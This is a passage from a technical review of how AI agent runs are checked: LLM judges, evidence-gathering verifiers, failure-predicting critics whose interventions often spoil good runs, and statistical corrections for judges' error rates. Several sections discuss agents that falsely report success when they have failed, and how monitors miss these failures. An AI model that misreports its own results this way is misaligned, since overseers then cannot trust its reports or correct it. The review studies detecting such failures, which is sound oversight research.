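| Phone apps | 15% / 30% | 17% / 15% | 8% / 12% | 18% |
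| Desktop tasks | 28% / 25% | 26% / 22% | 14% / 29% | 22% |
| Scientific software | 25% / 40% | 22% / 28% | 5% / 40% | 30% |

The verifier missed at most half as many failures as the screenshot judge in all three tests. It raised fewer false alarms than the screenshot judge only on phone apps, and slightly more on desktop tasks. These figures count every abstention as a failure, so they don't necessarily contradict the idea that better evidence reduces both errors.

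By the published rates, abstentions accounted for all four false alarms on phone apps, about 42 of 46 on desktop tasks, and 13 of 16 on scientific software. When the verifier reached a decision, it seldom failed a good run. But passing the undecided runs would raise the share of missed failures on desktop tasks from 14% to about 32%, slightly worse than the screenshot judge. The operator gets the full benefit only by sending undecided runs to a person, who would have to review between 18% and 30% of all runs.

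A further test on phone apps isolates the effect of evidence. When the verifier could look only at the screen, it reached a verdict on 45% of runs and wrongly flagged 14 of the 33 good ones, again counting abstentions as flags. When it could also check files and databases, it reached a verdict on 82% and wrongly flagged four good runs. It passed three of the 41 failed runs in both versions. The extra evidence removed ten false alarms without adding missed failures, which changing the threshold would not normally do.

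The gain is smaller when the verifier can read only a recording. On 1,019 recorded runs with human labels, its accuracy was 87.2%, compared with 87.0% for a single reading by the same model. On the 284 hardest runs, the verifier scored 70.4% and the single reading 57.0%. A single reading by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 89.7% on the full set and 69.7% on the hardest runs, so a stronger judge can replace much of the search when there is no new evidence to gather. The verifier also used about 350,000 tokens per recorded run, roughly ten times as many as three simpler judges combined.

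### Checking each claim against its source

A verifier can find the right file and still misreport its contents. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) address this in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* with Sauron, a system that splits the work among several model calls. An investigator searches both the record of the run and the final state, and proposes claims such as "the saved total is $1,147". A separate checker retrieves the cited source and rejects any claim that the source doesn't support. The investigator must base its verdict on claims that passed.

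The test of Sauron used 637 pairs of faulty and clean runs by a personal assistant, with 13 kinds of planted fault. It compared Sauron with two existing verifiers. Autorubric normally reads only the final reply and Gandalf normally inspects the final state, but here both also received the full record of the run. Every verifier used GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Verifier | Faults detected | Clean runs wrongly flagged |
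|---|---|---|
| Autorubric, reply only | 51% | 68% |
| Autorubric with full record | 84% | 13% |
| Gandalf, final state | 52% | 43% |
| Gandalf with full record | 74% | 7% |
| Sauron | 97% | 2% |

Both existing verifiers had lower error rates of both kinds when they could see the record, even with the same model. Many of the planted faults were visible only in the record, so the test shows how much the record helps when it is decisive. Real failures may depend on it less often.

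Sauron did much better than Gandalf even when both could see the record and the state, so access to the evidence doesn't fully explain the gap. The gap was widest when the two sources conflicted, as in one kind of fault where a tool reported a change that never reached the stored data. Gandalf flagged the clean runs slightly more often than the faulty ones, while Sauron classified all of them correctly. In a smaller experiment, hiding the record from Sauron lowered its F1 score by 0.15, while switching off the checks on its claims lowered it by only 0.03, so most of the benefit came from having the evidence.

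On 100 runs without planted faults, Sanayei and colleagues compared Sauron's verdicts with human verdicts on 2,586 requirements. Sauron missed 21 of the unmet requirements (about 3%) and wrongly rejected 44 of the met ones (about 2%). An operator who fails a run whenever Sauron marks a requirement unmet would see a higher error rate per run, because each run had about 26 requirements. If each of the 44 false alarms fell in a different run, 44 of the 100 runs would contain one.

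In 62 of the 65 disagreements, Sauron and the annotators agreed on the facts but read the requirement differently. One requirement asked for a billing date of May 22, 2026, and the agent's report gave it as May 22. Sauron rejected this because the year was missing, but the annotators accepted it. More evidence would not have changed the verdict, though clearer requirements might have.

Unlike VeriCUA's verifier, Sauron never abstains. If it runs out of time or queries, it marks the requirement as unmet and adds a note that evidence is missing. This happened in only two of the 65 disagreements, so it had little effect on the error rates here. It could matter more where records are incomplete. An operator would then need to read the notes to tell a proven failure from an unfinished search.

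Sauron also did less well on real errors than on planted ones. On the larger part of TRAIL, a collection of agent runs in which people had marked the errors, its F1 score for identifying types of error was 0.53, compared with 0.46 for both Gandalf and TRAIL's own judge. Grading each of the 100 assistant runs cost about $3, which is reasonable for expensive or risky tasks but may be too much for routine monitoring.

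### What voting adds

Asking a judge several times and taking the majority verdict might be an easier way to improve it, but only if the votes don't share the same mistakes. If each of three votes were wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would be wrong with probability 3(0.2)² − 2(0.2)³, or about 10%. In Im's study, the main judge passed 92% of the runs that the benchmark's own check had marked as failures. Asking it again would have changed almost nothing, because it gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of runs.

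Mohammadi found no measurable gain from taking the majority of three step-checking verdicts, although it tripled the computing time. The majority missed 42 of the 50 unsupported claims, and 32 of those received no votes for an alarm. The number of votes needed for an alarm is also a threshold, and lowering it to one would have raised recall on unsupported claims from 16% to 36% but doubled the false alarms on clean runs from one to two. With 5% of runs faulty, the share of correct alarms would have fallen from 82% to 70%.

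Voting can help when a judge's mistakes are more random. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 2,458 human-labeled requirements for research reports and coding runs. Majority voting made the verdicts more reliable, but each additional vote helped less. Even without voting, the best models averaged 94.7% accuracy across met and unmet requirements in research reports and 89.4% in coding runs, about the same as individual human annotators.

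Votes are more useful if they rest on different evidence. On a set of difficult phone-app runs, *VeriCUA* combined three passes that all used code and structured data, and found only a modest gain over the best single pass. Adding a pass that used images raised agreement with the benchmark to 87%, and the image pass still helped when the total number of passes stayed the same.

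## Does acting on an alarm help?

A correct alarm is useful only if the operator can do something about the failure, such as sending the agent a hint, restarting the task, stopping the run, or handing it over to a stronger model or a person. People who prefer to wait expect these interventions to spoil more runs than they rescue, while people who prefer early alarms expect the opposite. Researchers have to run the same tasks with and without the intervention to find out who is right.

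### An accurate critic that made agents worse

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a critic to predict during a run whether it would fail. The critic's AUROC was 0.94 on tasks outside its training data. They then used it to monitor agents built on three models. When the predicted probability of failure exceeded 60%, the software around the agent responded with either a rollback, which undid the latest action and let the agent try again, or a warning, which left the action in place but told the agent that it might lead to failure. Each run could have at most three interventions.

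The tasks came from HotpotQA, GAIA (assistant tasks that require web searches and other tools) and ALFWorld (simulated household chores). The last column below gives the range over four versions, each pairing rollbacks or warnings with raw or recalibrated critic scores.

| Benchmark | Agent's model | Success without interventions | Success with interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
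| HotpotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| HotpotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

On HotpotQA and GAIA, no version raised any model's success rate, and MiniMax lost between 25 and 35 points. On ALFWorld, where the agents almost always failed, the effects were small. The only clear gain was Qwen's rise from 5.8% to 8.6%, but even that is tentative because the test could reliably detect only differences of about 4 points or more.

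In all the spoiled runs, the agent would have succeeded within its first two steps if left alone. One question was which star of *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The agent already had the answer, Laurie Metcalf, but the first intervention made it search. The search triggered another intervention, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. On HotpotQA, the share of MiniMax's runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

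These results suggest waiting a few steps before intervening, as Vasudev and colleagues recommend. On HotpotQA, Qwen's success rate was 53% when rollbacks were allowed only after step 5, compared with 51% when the critic could intervene at any time. But on ALFWorld, the same delay removed the gain. Late warnings left Qwen's success rate at 5.8%, and late rollbacks lowered it to 4.3%. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they fit the idea that waiting avoids disrupting good runs and also misses some chances to rescue failing ones.

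The critic also raised many false alarms despite its high AUROC. In one pass through the 100 HotpotQA questions, Qwen failed 42 without interventions, but 78 runs had three or more interventions when the critic was active. The critic must therefore have interrupted at least 36 of the 58 questions that Qwen could answer alone, a false-alarm rate of at least 62%. Changing the threshold did not solve the problem, as Qwen's success rate never exceeded 54% with thresholds from 40% to 90%. Rolling back at random steps, as often as the critic did, gave a success rate of 49%, only slightly below the critic's 51%.

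If the critic had raised no false alarms and intervened only on runs that were going to fail, success on HotpotQA would have risen only moderately, by 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax. Most failing runs still failed after a rollback.

### The break-even condition

Whether interventions help overall depends on three rates. Let p be the share of runs that fail without intervention, r the share of those failures that the intervention rescues, and d the share of successes that it spoils. Intervening gains p × r and loses (1 − p) × d, so it raises the success rate when

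pr > (1 − p)d, which is the same as p > d / (r + d).

Suppose an intervention rescues 20% of the runs that would have failed (r = 0.2) and spoils 10% of the runs that would have succeeded (d = 0.1). It then helps overall only if more than a third of runs would have failed without it (p > 1/3). If 40 of 100 runs would have failed, the intervention rescues eight and spoils six. If 20 would have failed, it rescues four and spoils eight.

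In the HotpotQA pass described above, interventions rescued seven of Qwen's 42 failures and turned 11 of its 58 successes into failures. That makes r 17% and d 19%, so Qwen would have had to fail more than 53% of the time for the interventions to help. It failed 42% of the time, and the interventions left it with four fewer correct answers.

Vasudev and colleagues propose measuring the three rates in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before switching on interventions. Their 50-task pilot with Qwen on ALFWorld gave a failure rate of 89%, r of 12% and d of 56%. The failure rate was above the break-even point of 82%, so the pilot correctly predicted a gain. But the agent solved only about five of the 50 tasks in each pass, so the estimate of d is very rough. An agent that usually succeeds would produce too few failures to estimate r.

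The condition is arithmetic, so it always holds for the runs used to measure the three rates, but it can fail when an operator uses r and d from other tasks. Vasudev and colleagues report an r of 17% and a d of 22% for Qwen over HotpotQA and GAIA combined. Since Qwen failed 81% of GAIA tasks, those rates predict a gain of almost 10 points there, but its success rate fell by at least four. The combined counts are also suspect, because they list 66 rescued runs and only 31 spoiled ones, even though Qwen's success rate fell on both benchmarks.

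### Correcting only the flagged runs

An operator who intervenes only after an alarm doesn't affect the other runs, so the same calculation applies to the flagged runs alone. Here p becomes the alarm's precision, the share of flagged runs that would have failed. With r at 0.2 and d at 0.1, more than a third of the alarms must be correct for intervention to help.

The detector in the earlier base-rate example, which flagged 80 failures and 90 successes among 1,000 runs, meets that threshold. Intervening on the runs it flagged would rescue 16 and spoil nine, while intervening on all 1,000 would rescue 20 and spoil 90. But if only 50 of the 1,000 runs failed, the detector's precision would drop to 30%, and intervening on the flagged runs would do slightly more harm than good.

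This works only if r and d are the same among flagged runs as in the runs used to estimate them. A detector may be best at recognising hopeless runs, and then its alarms are accurate but r is close to zero. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested this by restoring agents to an earlier point in a run and trying each available action from there. The agent could continue, hand over to an expert, or quit. They scored each action by its result minus its costs, and quitting scored zero.

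On ALFWorld, handing over was the best choice at 46% of the points with a predicted failure risk above 70%, and quitting was best at 48%. The two kinds of case were mixed along the risk scale, so no threshold could separate them. Recalibrating one confidence score cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not improve the resulting decisions.

Changing what the predictor learned did help. Zhang and colleagues kept the same inputs and the same type of model but trained it to estimate the value of a hand-over instead of the risk of failure. The average loss compared with the best possible action fell from 0.51 to 0.09. That test used an idealised expert, so they also tried a real one, GPT-5.4, on 300 new tasks.

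| What triggers a hand-over | Runs handed over | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted failure | 48% | 37% |
| Predicted benefit of each action | 35% | 45% |

The agents used small models, and the method requires an environment that researchers can restore and replay. The advantage was small on two reasoning benchmarks, where the only help available was the model checking its own answer. If the available help rarely changes the result, choosing better when to use it can't improve the result much.

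### What a reset costs a robot

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) made similar comparisons for robot arms in a simulator. They saved the state of 1,562 attempts every few steps and resumed from the saved states 128,340 times. In some continuations the robot carried on as before, and in others it first ran a fixed recovery routine of pausing, releasing anything it was holding and pulling back.

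One robot policy failed 66 attempts. Of these failures, 14 had at least one saved state from which simply continuing would probably have worked. Using the recovery routine raised that number to 33. But on a deliberately weakened version of the same policy, which failed 87 attempts, the routine lowered the number from 51 to 41. The same intervention can therefore help one policy and hurt another, as rollbacks did with language agents.

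They also calculated whether stopping a robot and resetting the scene for a new attempt is worthwhile. They count one reset as ten times the running time of a typical successful attempt. A failed attempt runs for 220 steps, equivalent to 0.23 resets, and then needs a reset anyway, so a perfect alarm at the first step would save only 0.23 resets per failure. A false alarm adds up to 1.3 resets, because the scene is reset unnecessarily and the robot has to do the task again. With 13.7% of attempts failing, there are about 16 failures for every 100 successes. Stopping all 16 immediately would save 3.6 resets, which three false alarms could cancel out.

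Across the two main policies, the break-even false-alarm rate for a perfect detector was only 2.0% to 3.3%. It was even lower for real monitors. One that flagged robots making no progress caught 88% of failures, but on average only at step 133, when much of the time was already gone. Its break-even rate was 1.0%, and its actual false-alarm rate was 7.3%. None of the 15 comparisons between real monitors and never intervening showed a reliable saving, although most of the monitors had good detection scores.

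These percentages don't apply to language agents, mainly because software is much easier to reset than a physical scene. If the same formula includes no penalty for a reset, and false alarms still come about halfway through the run, the perfect detector's limit rises from about 3% to 44%. A language agent that has already sent an email or made a payment is closer to the robot's situation, since a restart can't undo those actions and may repeat them.

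RESCUE may also undervalue alarms for language agents. Every failure in its simulations was a timeout, so its cost model could assume that a failed task always got another attempt. When a language agent falsely reports success, nobody tries again. A correct alarm could then save the whole task, rather than just avoid the rest of an attempt that would have failed. Zhang and colleagues show that the method of comparing different actions from the same state can also be used with language agents.

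### Calling in a stronger model

The best evidence for acting on alarms comes from the cascade that Kumar and colleagues built around CURA, their alarm for desktop agents. With the false-alarm limit set at 20%, when the alarm went off, Claude Opus 5 read the task, the plan, the latest steps and the screen, then gave the agent a short correction or ordered a new plan. It could intervene at most twice per run.

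With this help, the agent completed 23 of the 70 tasks it had previously failed. It also completed 23 when Opus 5 planned all 70 tasks from the start. The alarm went off in 38 of the 70 retries, so this approach used the stronger model in about half as many runs. With the alarm, the agent completed six tasks that it failed when Opus 5 planned from the start.

The alarm had also flagged 46 of the agent's 290 successful runs. When Kumar and colleagues reran those tasks with the stronger model on call, the agent failed eight of them. The number of completed tasks therefore rose from 290 to 305 (290 − 8 + 23) out of 361, or from 80.3% to 84.5%.

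If all 23 recoveries followed an alarm, r was 61% among the flagged failures and d was 17% among the flagged successes. The break-even precision was then 22%, compared with an actual precision of 45% (38 of 84 flagged tasks). But an agent sometimes succeeds on a second attempt without any help, and Kumar and colleagues estimate that this could explain 13 of the recoveries. Counting only the other ten lowers r to 26% and raises the break-even precision to 40%, only slightly below the actual 45%. Some of the eight losses may also be due to chance on the rerun, and excluding those would favor the cascade by lowering d and the break-even precision.

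The gain also depends on how often the agent fails, which was about one run in five here. If one run in 20 failed and the other rates stayed the same, the cascade would rescue about 16 of every 1,000 runs and spoil about 26. As the agent improves, the operator would need a stricter alarm or a less disruptive intervention to avoid spoiling more runs than the cascade rescues.

### Two monitors with many false alarms

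A monitor can also make an agent abstain, so that the user gets no answer. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested such a monitor on agents that used simulated tools for weather, calendars and medical records. The monitor made the agent abstain after a second tool error, or when the answer contained a number that no tool had returned.

With an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, the monitor withheld a third of the answers, and the share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have produced most of that drop, lowering the share to 37.1%. These figures also came from an unreliable text-matching rule.

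Gurram then rescored the runs with a program that compared each answer with what the correct tool calls return. The program could check 475 tasks, and the monitor had abstained on 186 of them. In a separate run without the monitor, the agent answered 100 of those 186 wrongly and 86 correctly. A random choice of 186 tasks would have included about 130 wrong answers, so the monitor did worse than chance. Correct answers fell from 144 without the monitor to 41 with it. Some of that drop is ordinary variation between runs, but Gurram withdrew an earlier claim that the monitor helped. One trivial cause of the false alarms was that the monitor treated list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported figures.

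A false alarm does much less harm if the agent keeps its work and gets something specific to check. *CP-AGENT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for programming contests. When a program passes the contest's public tests, the agent generates extra ones. To get the expected results, it runs 16 slow but simple solutions and keeps a result only if at least nine agree. If the program fails an extra test, the agent sees the failure and revises the program.

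In a check of 117 programs that had passed the public tests, the extra tests flagged 40 of the 51 wrong programs and 19 of the 66 correct ones, a false-alarm rate of 29%. That rate would do serious harm if every flagged program were discarded. Yet adding the tests raised the share of problems solved from 44.3% to 46.1% on one benchmark and from 32.2% to 33.1% on another. Those gains are only a few problems, but they suggest that the false alarms mostly caused extra work. The average cost rose from $0.027 to $0.043 per problem. The agent could still fail a task after a false alarm if it changed a correct program to satisfy a wrong test, or ran out of attempts.

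### What a false alarm costs under each response

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Measured example |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | The agent may abandon a correct approach | Warnings lowered MiniMax's HotpotQA score from 64% to about 36% |
| Restart | The agent loses its work, and the new attempt may fail | A reset robot lost up to 1.3 resets |
| Stop | The user loses a correct result | Gurram's monitor withheld 86 correct answers |
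| Help from a stronger model | The operator pays for the help, which may also do harm | CURA's cascade lost 8 of 46 flagged successes |

Hints are easy to send, but their effect is hard to predict. When Vasudev and colleagues replaced the standard warning with a longer one that the agent's own model wrote for the situation, Qwen's score on HotpotQA rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, but MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. The longer warning contained no new evidence about the task. CP-Agent's agent may have responded better to being told that its work was wrong because the failed tests gave it such evidence.

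If every attempt starts from the same clean state, the break-even precision for restarts is the agent's normal failure rate. Restarting every run would leave the average success rate unchanged, because second attempts are as good as first ones. The gain pr therefore equals the loss (1 − p)d when p is the normal failure rate. Restarting flagged runs raises the success rate if they fail more often than average, as long as r and d are the same for them as for all runs. They won't be if the detector only recognises hard tasks, since the new attempt faces the same task. Gurram's monitor would not meet even the first condition, because the runs it flagged failed less often than average.

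The operator can avoid losing the first attempt by keeping both attempts and choosing the better one. On HotpotQA, always choosing the better of two complete runs would have gained 7 to 11 points, and for all three models this was more than perfectly timed rollbacks would have gained. But when Vasudev and colleagues had their critic choose on questions where only one run succeeded, it picked the successful run for seven of 11 questions with GLM and two of eight with Qwen.

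Stopping a run can never raise the success rate, because it rescues no failing runs (r = 0) and turns every run that would have succeeded into a failure (d = 1). The break-even precision is therefore 100%. Kumar and colleagues calculated that stopping runs at an alarm with a 10% false-alarm rate would cut the agent's token use by 28% but lower its success rate from 80.3% to 72.3%. Stopping makes sense when the saving is worth that loss, or when a wrong result does more harm than no result, as with a mistaken payment.

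Handing a run to a person mainly takes that person's time, if the agent's work stays intact and the user can wait. At 25% precision, the person would check four runs for each real failure. That could be reasonable for large refunds but not for restaurant recommendations.

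## Can a success rate be trusted when the judge's errors are known?

Even if acting on single alarms does more harm than good, an operator may need to know how often an agent fails, for instance to decide whether to release it. Operators usually have a judge grade thousands of runs and report the share it passes. That share is wrong unless the judge's missed failures and false alarms cancel out. But an operator who knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake can correct the share without a better judge.

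### How a judge's mistakes distort the total

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that misses 30% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of good answers. If half of an agent's runs fail, this judge correctly flags 35% of all runs and wrongly flags 5%, so it reports a failure rate of 40%. If only 5% of runs fail, it correctly flags 3.5% and wrongly flags 9.5%, so it reports 13%.

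The judge's false alarms and missed failures cancel out when exactly a quarter of the runs fail. If more runs fail, the judge makes the agent look better than it is, and if fewer fail, it makes the agent look worse. The judge also understates progress. If an agent's failure rate fell from 50% to 5%, a drop of 45 percentage points, the reported rate would fall by only 27 points.

### The Rogan-Gladen estimator

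Doctors face the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen gave the correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). It uses the judge's recall and its specificity, which is one minus the false-alarm rate. Every flag is either a true alarm or a false one, so

observed rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

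Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed rate + specificity − 1 = true rate × (recall + specificity − 1)

and dividing gives the estimator:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 4% of runs, its specificity is 99% and its recall is 22%. The true failure rate is 0.03 / 0.21, or about 14%. In 1,000 runs, 143 would fail. The judge would catch 31 of them and raise nine false alarms, for a total of 40 flags, the number the operator saw.

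The answer depends heavily on the judge's recall. The 22% recall comes from the coffee-ordering agent, and its 95% interval runs from 6.3% to 54.7%.

| Recall | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 54.7% | 6% |
| 22% | 14% |
| 6.3% | 57% |

An agent with a reported success rate of 96% could therefore really succeed 94% of the time or 43% of the time.

Small errors in the estimated false-alarm rate also matter when the judge flags few runs. With recall fixed at 22%, a false-alarm rate of 0% would give a corrected failure rate of 18%, and 3% would give 5%. At 4%, false alarms would explain every flag, and the corrected rate would be zero. Even if the judge flagged none of 100 good runs, its false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%.

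A medical example in Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, has the same weakness. Of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, 12 (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, but the standard error is 3.7 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from zero to almost 10%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the test's specificity, which researchers had measured on only 32 uninfected people.

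### When the gate flags nothing

In the ordering-agent study, Zhang and colleagues tried to apply the estimator to a release gate that had passed every conversation. Because the observed failure rate was zero, the top of the fraction is specificity − 1, which is zero or negative, so the corrected rate is at most zero. Yet people had confirmed 23 defects. If the gate's recall and false-alarm rate for these defects are both zero, the bottom of the fraction is also zero, and any true failure rate would produce the same observed rate of zero.

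Zhang and colleagues conclude that a gate's report of 0% is no evidence of the true rate without separate human data. This is right for a gate that has never caught a defect, but not for every gate that reports 0%. If tests had shown that a gate catches half of all faulty conversations, no flags in 220 conversations would be good evidence that fewer than 3% were faulty.

They also calculated what share of conversations would be faulty if a gate flagged 10% of them. With recall between 18% and 22% and specificity between 95% and 100%, the true share would be between 29% and 56%. They treat this range as an illustration because nobody had measured the specificity. Their recall was also measured over recurring problems, while the formula needs the share of individual faulty cases that the gate flags. They estimate that a proper calibration would take about 200 human-labelled examples.

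Counting defects directly was more informative. The two annotators found 16 faulty conversations in 80, which gives a 95% interval of 13% to 30% for the true rate, or somewhat higher if both missed some defects.

### How many runs people have to label

To measure recall and specificity, people label a sample of runs that the judge has also graded. Lee and colleagues give an interval that allows for the limited size of this sample. Leaving out some small adjustments, the 95% margin of error is

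1.96 × √[o(1 − o)/n + t²r(1 − r)/m₁ + (1 − t)²s(1 − s)/m₀] / (r + s − 1)

Here o is the observed failure rate, t the corrected rate, r the recall and s the specificity. The judge has graded n runs, and people have labelled m₁ failed runs and m₀ good ones. Grading more runs with the judge shrinks only the first term, so the number of human labels soon limits how precise the corrected rate can be.

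In one of the paper's examples, about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide, but that example is unusually favourable. The judge passes 30% of the answers. Given its error rates, the estimated success rate is zero, so about half of the interval falls below zero and is cut off. If the same judge passed 50%, the formula would require about 880 labels, split equally between good and bad answers.

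Splitting the labels unequally between good and failed runs can work better than splitting them evenly. If the judge flags few runs, most runs are probably good, and a small error in the estimated false-alarm rate affects nearly all of them. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten runs of each kind first, then using the judge's estimated error rates to decide how to divide the remaining labels.

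Sometimes it is better to ignore the judge. Suppose people label 200 random runs to calibrate the judge with 22% recall. About 29 of these runs will have failed. The corrected failure rate will be 14%, plus or minus 12 points, no matter how many other runs the judge grades. Counting the failures among the 200 labeled runs would give a margin of about 5 points.

Lee and colleagues' formula implies that a judge that is equally accurate on good and failed runs must be right at least 85% of the time for this correction to beat a direct count, or about 96% of the time if only 5% of runs fail. None of the seven judges they tested on people's preferences between chatbot answers was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

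### Starting from the human count

Prediction-powered inference avoids this waste by starting with the failure rate among the labelled runs and using the judge only to adjust it:

estimate = failure rate in the labelled sample + λ × (share flagged elsewhere − share flagged in the sample)

If people find that 14% of the sample failed, and the judge flags 6% of the sample but only 4% of the other runs, the sample was probably a little worse than average. With λ = 1, the estimate drops to 12%. The PPI++ version chooses λ from the data. If the judge is poor, λ is near zero and the human estimate stays almost unchanged.

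In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the Rogan-Gladen estimator with PPI++ on people's choices between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using human labels for a random 10% of each dataset. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen, which is almost useless, and 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++. But the 41 to 49 human labels alone would give intervals roughly 24 to 26 points wide by the standard formula, so these weak judges seem to have added nothing.

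Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how much a judge adds. With N_lab labelled runs out of N, prediction-powered inference is about as precise as a direct count of

N_lab / (1 − ρ²(1 − N_lab/N))

runs, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. If people label 50 of 1,000 runs and ρ² is 0.4, the 50 labels are worth about 81. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and advises dropping the judge if it is below 0.2. The judge with 22% recall has a ρ² of only 0.14.

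Arawjo also recommends human labels for at least 30 randomly chosen runs from each system being compared, with 15 as the minimum. Thirty is too few to measure recall when failures are rare. If 5% of runs fail, a random 30 will contain one or two failures on average, and about a fifth of such samples will contain none. The operator should also tune the judge's prompt on separate runs, because a judge tuned on the labelled sample will look more accurate on it than it really is.

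A judge's scores need correcting even when the judge agrees closely with humans. In one of Arawjo's simulations, the two had a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, conventionally considered almost perfect agreement. Statistical tests on the raw judge scores still falsely showed a difference between two equally good systems about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

An operator may only need to show that the failure rate is below a limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert that limit into the share of runs the judge would flag, then lower it to allow for uncertainty about the judge. For example, if the judge has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, a 10% limit corresponds to 12.5% of runs flagged. If the calibration sample had only ten failed runs and 90 good ones, the agent would pass only if the judge flagged fewer than about 8.5% of its runs. In Feng and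 colleagues' tests, prediction-powered methods usually recognised more of the acceptable models than this method did. They also warn that their approximation may become inaccurate when failures are rare.

### Whether the error rates carry over

Both methods assume that the judge behaves on the unlabelled runs as it did on the labelled ones. The Rogan-Gladen estimator still works if the agent starts failing more or less often, provided that the judge's recall and specificity don't change. But Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference can be biased when the failure rate changes, so it needs a labelled sample from the runs whose failure rate the operator wants to know.

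Recall can change even if the judge doesn't, because it is an average over different kinds of failure. Suppose a judge catches 90% of the failures that an agent admits and 10% of those it reports as successes. If the two kinds are equally common, the judge's recall is 50%. If a new version of the agent admits only a fifth of its failures, recall falls to 26%. If 10% of the new version's runs fail and the judge's false-alarm rate is 1%, the judge would flag 3.5% of runs. Correcting that figure with the old recall would give a failure rate of about 5%, half the true rate.

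Correcting a judge's results for its known errors can give an impossible failure rate, a sign that the error rates may not apply to the runs being judged. As long as the judge's recall is higher than its false-alarm rate, the share of runs it flags should lie between the two. The WebVoyager judge flagged only 9.4% of the benchmark runs by an agent built on GPT-5, but when Rosset and colleagues compared it with human labels on other runs, every version of the judge flagged at least 12% of the good ones. Combining those figures gives a negative failure rate. Either the judge was more lenient on the benchmark, or the labelled samples were too small to measure its false-alarm rate accurately. A plausible failure rate doesn't show that the error rates are right, because wrong error rates can easily produce one.

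Operators can reduce the problem by correcting different kinds of run separately. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) groups cases by how confident the judge is and estimates the judge's error rates within each group. It also uses the labels to limit those rates to a plausible range, which adds a little bias but makes the estimates steadier. The grouped version lowered the average squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, and it helped most when labels were scarce.

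Researchers often have to assume that a judge's error rates are stable. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments from reviewers of scientific papers were similar. The researchers measured GPT-5.4's error rates on 164 labelled pairs and used them to correct the results for 65,704 pairs. To get an uncertainty interval, they repeated the calculation 10,000 times with resampled papers and randomly varied error rates. The interval allows for chance errors in the 164 labels, but not for the possibility that GPT-5.4 does worse on some kinds of pair. The paper lists constant error rates as an assumption.

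### How a comparison can reverse

Comparing two agents is riskier than measuring one, because the judge may detect one agent's failures more easily than the other's. This could happen if one agent usually admits its failures and the other usually claims success even when it fails.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 10% | 20% |
| Judge's recall | 80% | 30% |
| Judge's false-alarm rate | 2% | 2% |
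| Failure rate the judge reports | 9.8% | 7.6% |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 10% | 7.2% |
| Corrected with each agent's own error rates | 10% | 20% |

Agent B fails twice as often as A but looks better in the judge's report. Correcting both agents with A's error rates slightly widens B's apparent lead. A shared correction divides the reported difference by recall + specificity − 1, which is between 0 and 1 for any useful but imperfect judge, so it enlarges the difference and can never reverse it. Agents do differ in this way, as the wide range of false-success shares in Advani's customer-service data showed.

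*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such a reversal in answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but two judges' raw scores put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. A Rogan-Gladen correction shared by both models widened these gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points, with 95% intervals that firmly excluded a tie. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen.

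Calibrating each model separately with PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points, and most of the intervals still excluded the true difference. The separate Rogan-Gladen intervals were around 100 points wide. Fiedler therefore recommends measuring recall + specificity − 1 for each model and distrusting a shared correction if the values clearly differ. A shared correction can be wrong even when they don't clearly differ, as on maths questions, where it put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind although the models were practically tied.

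### A corrected total doesn't identify the failed runs

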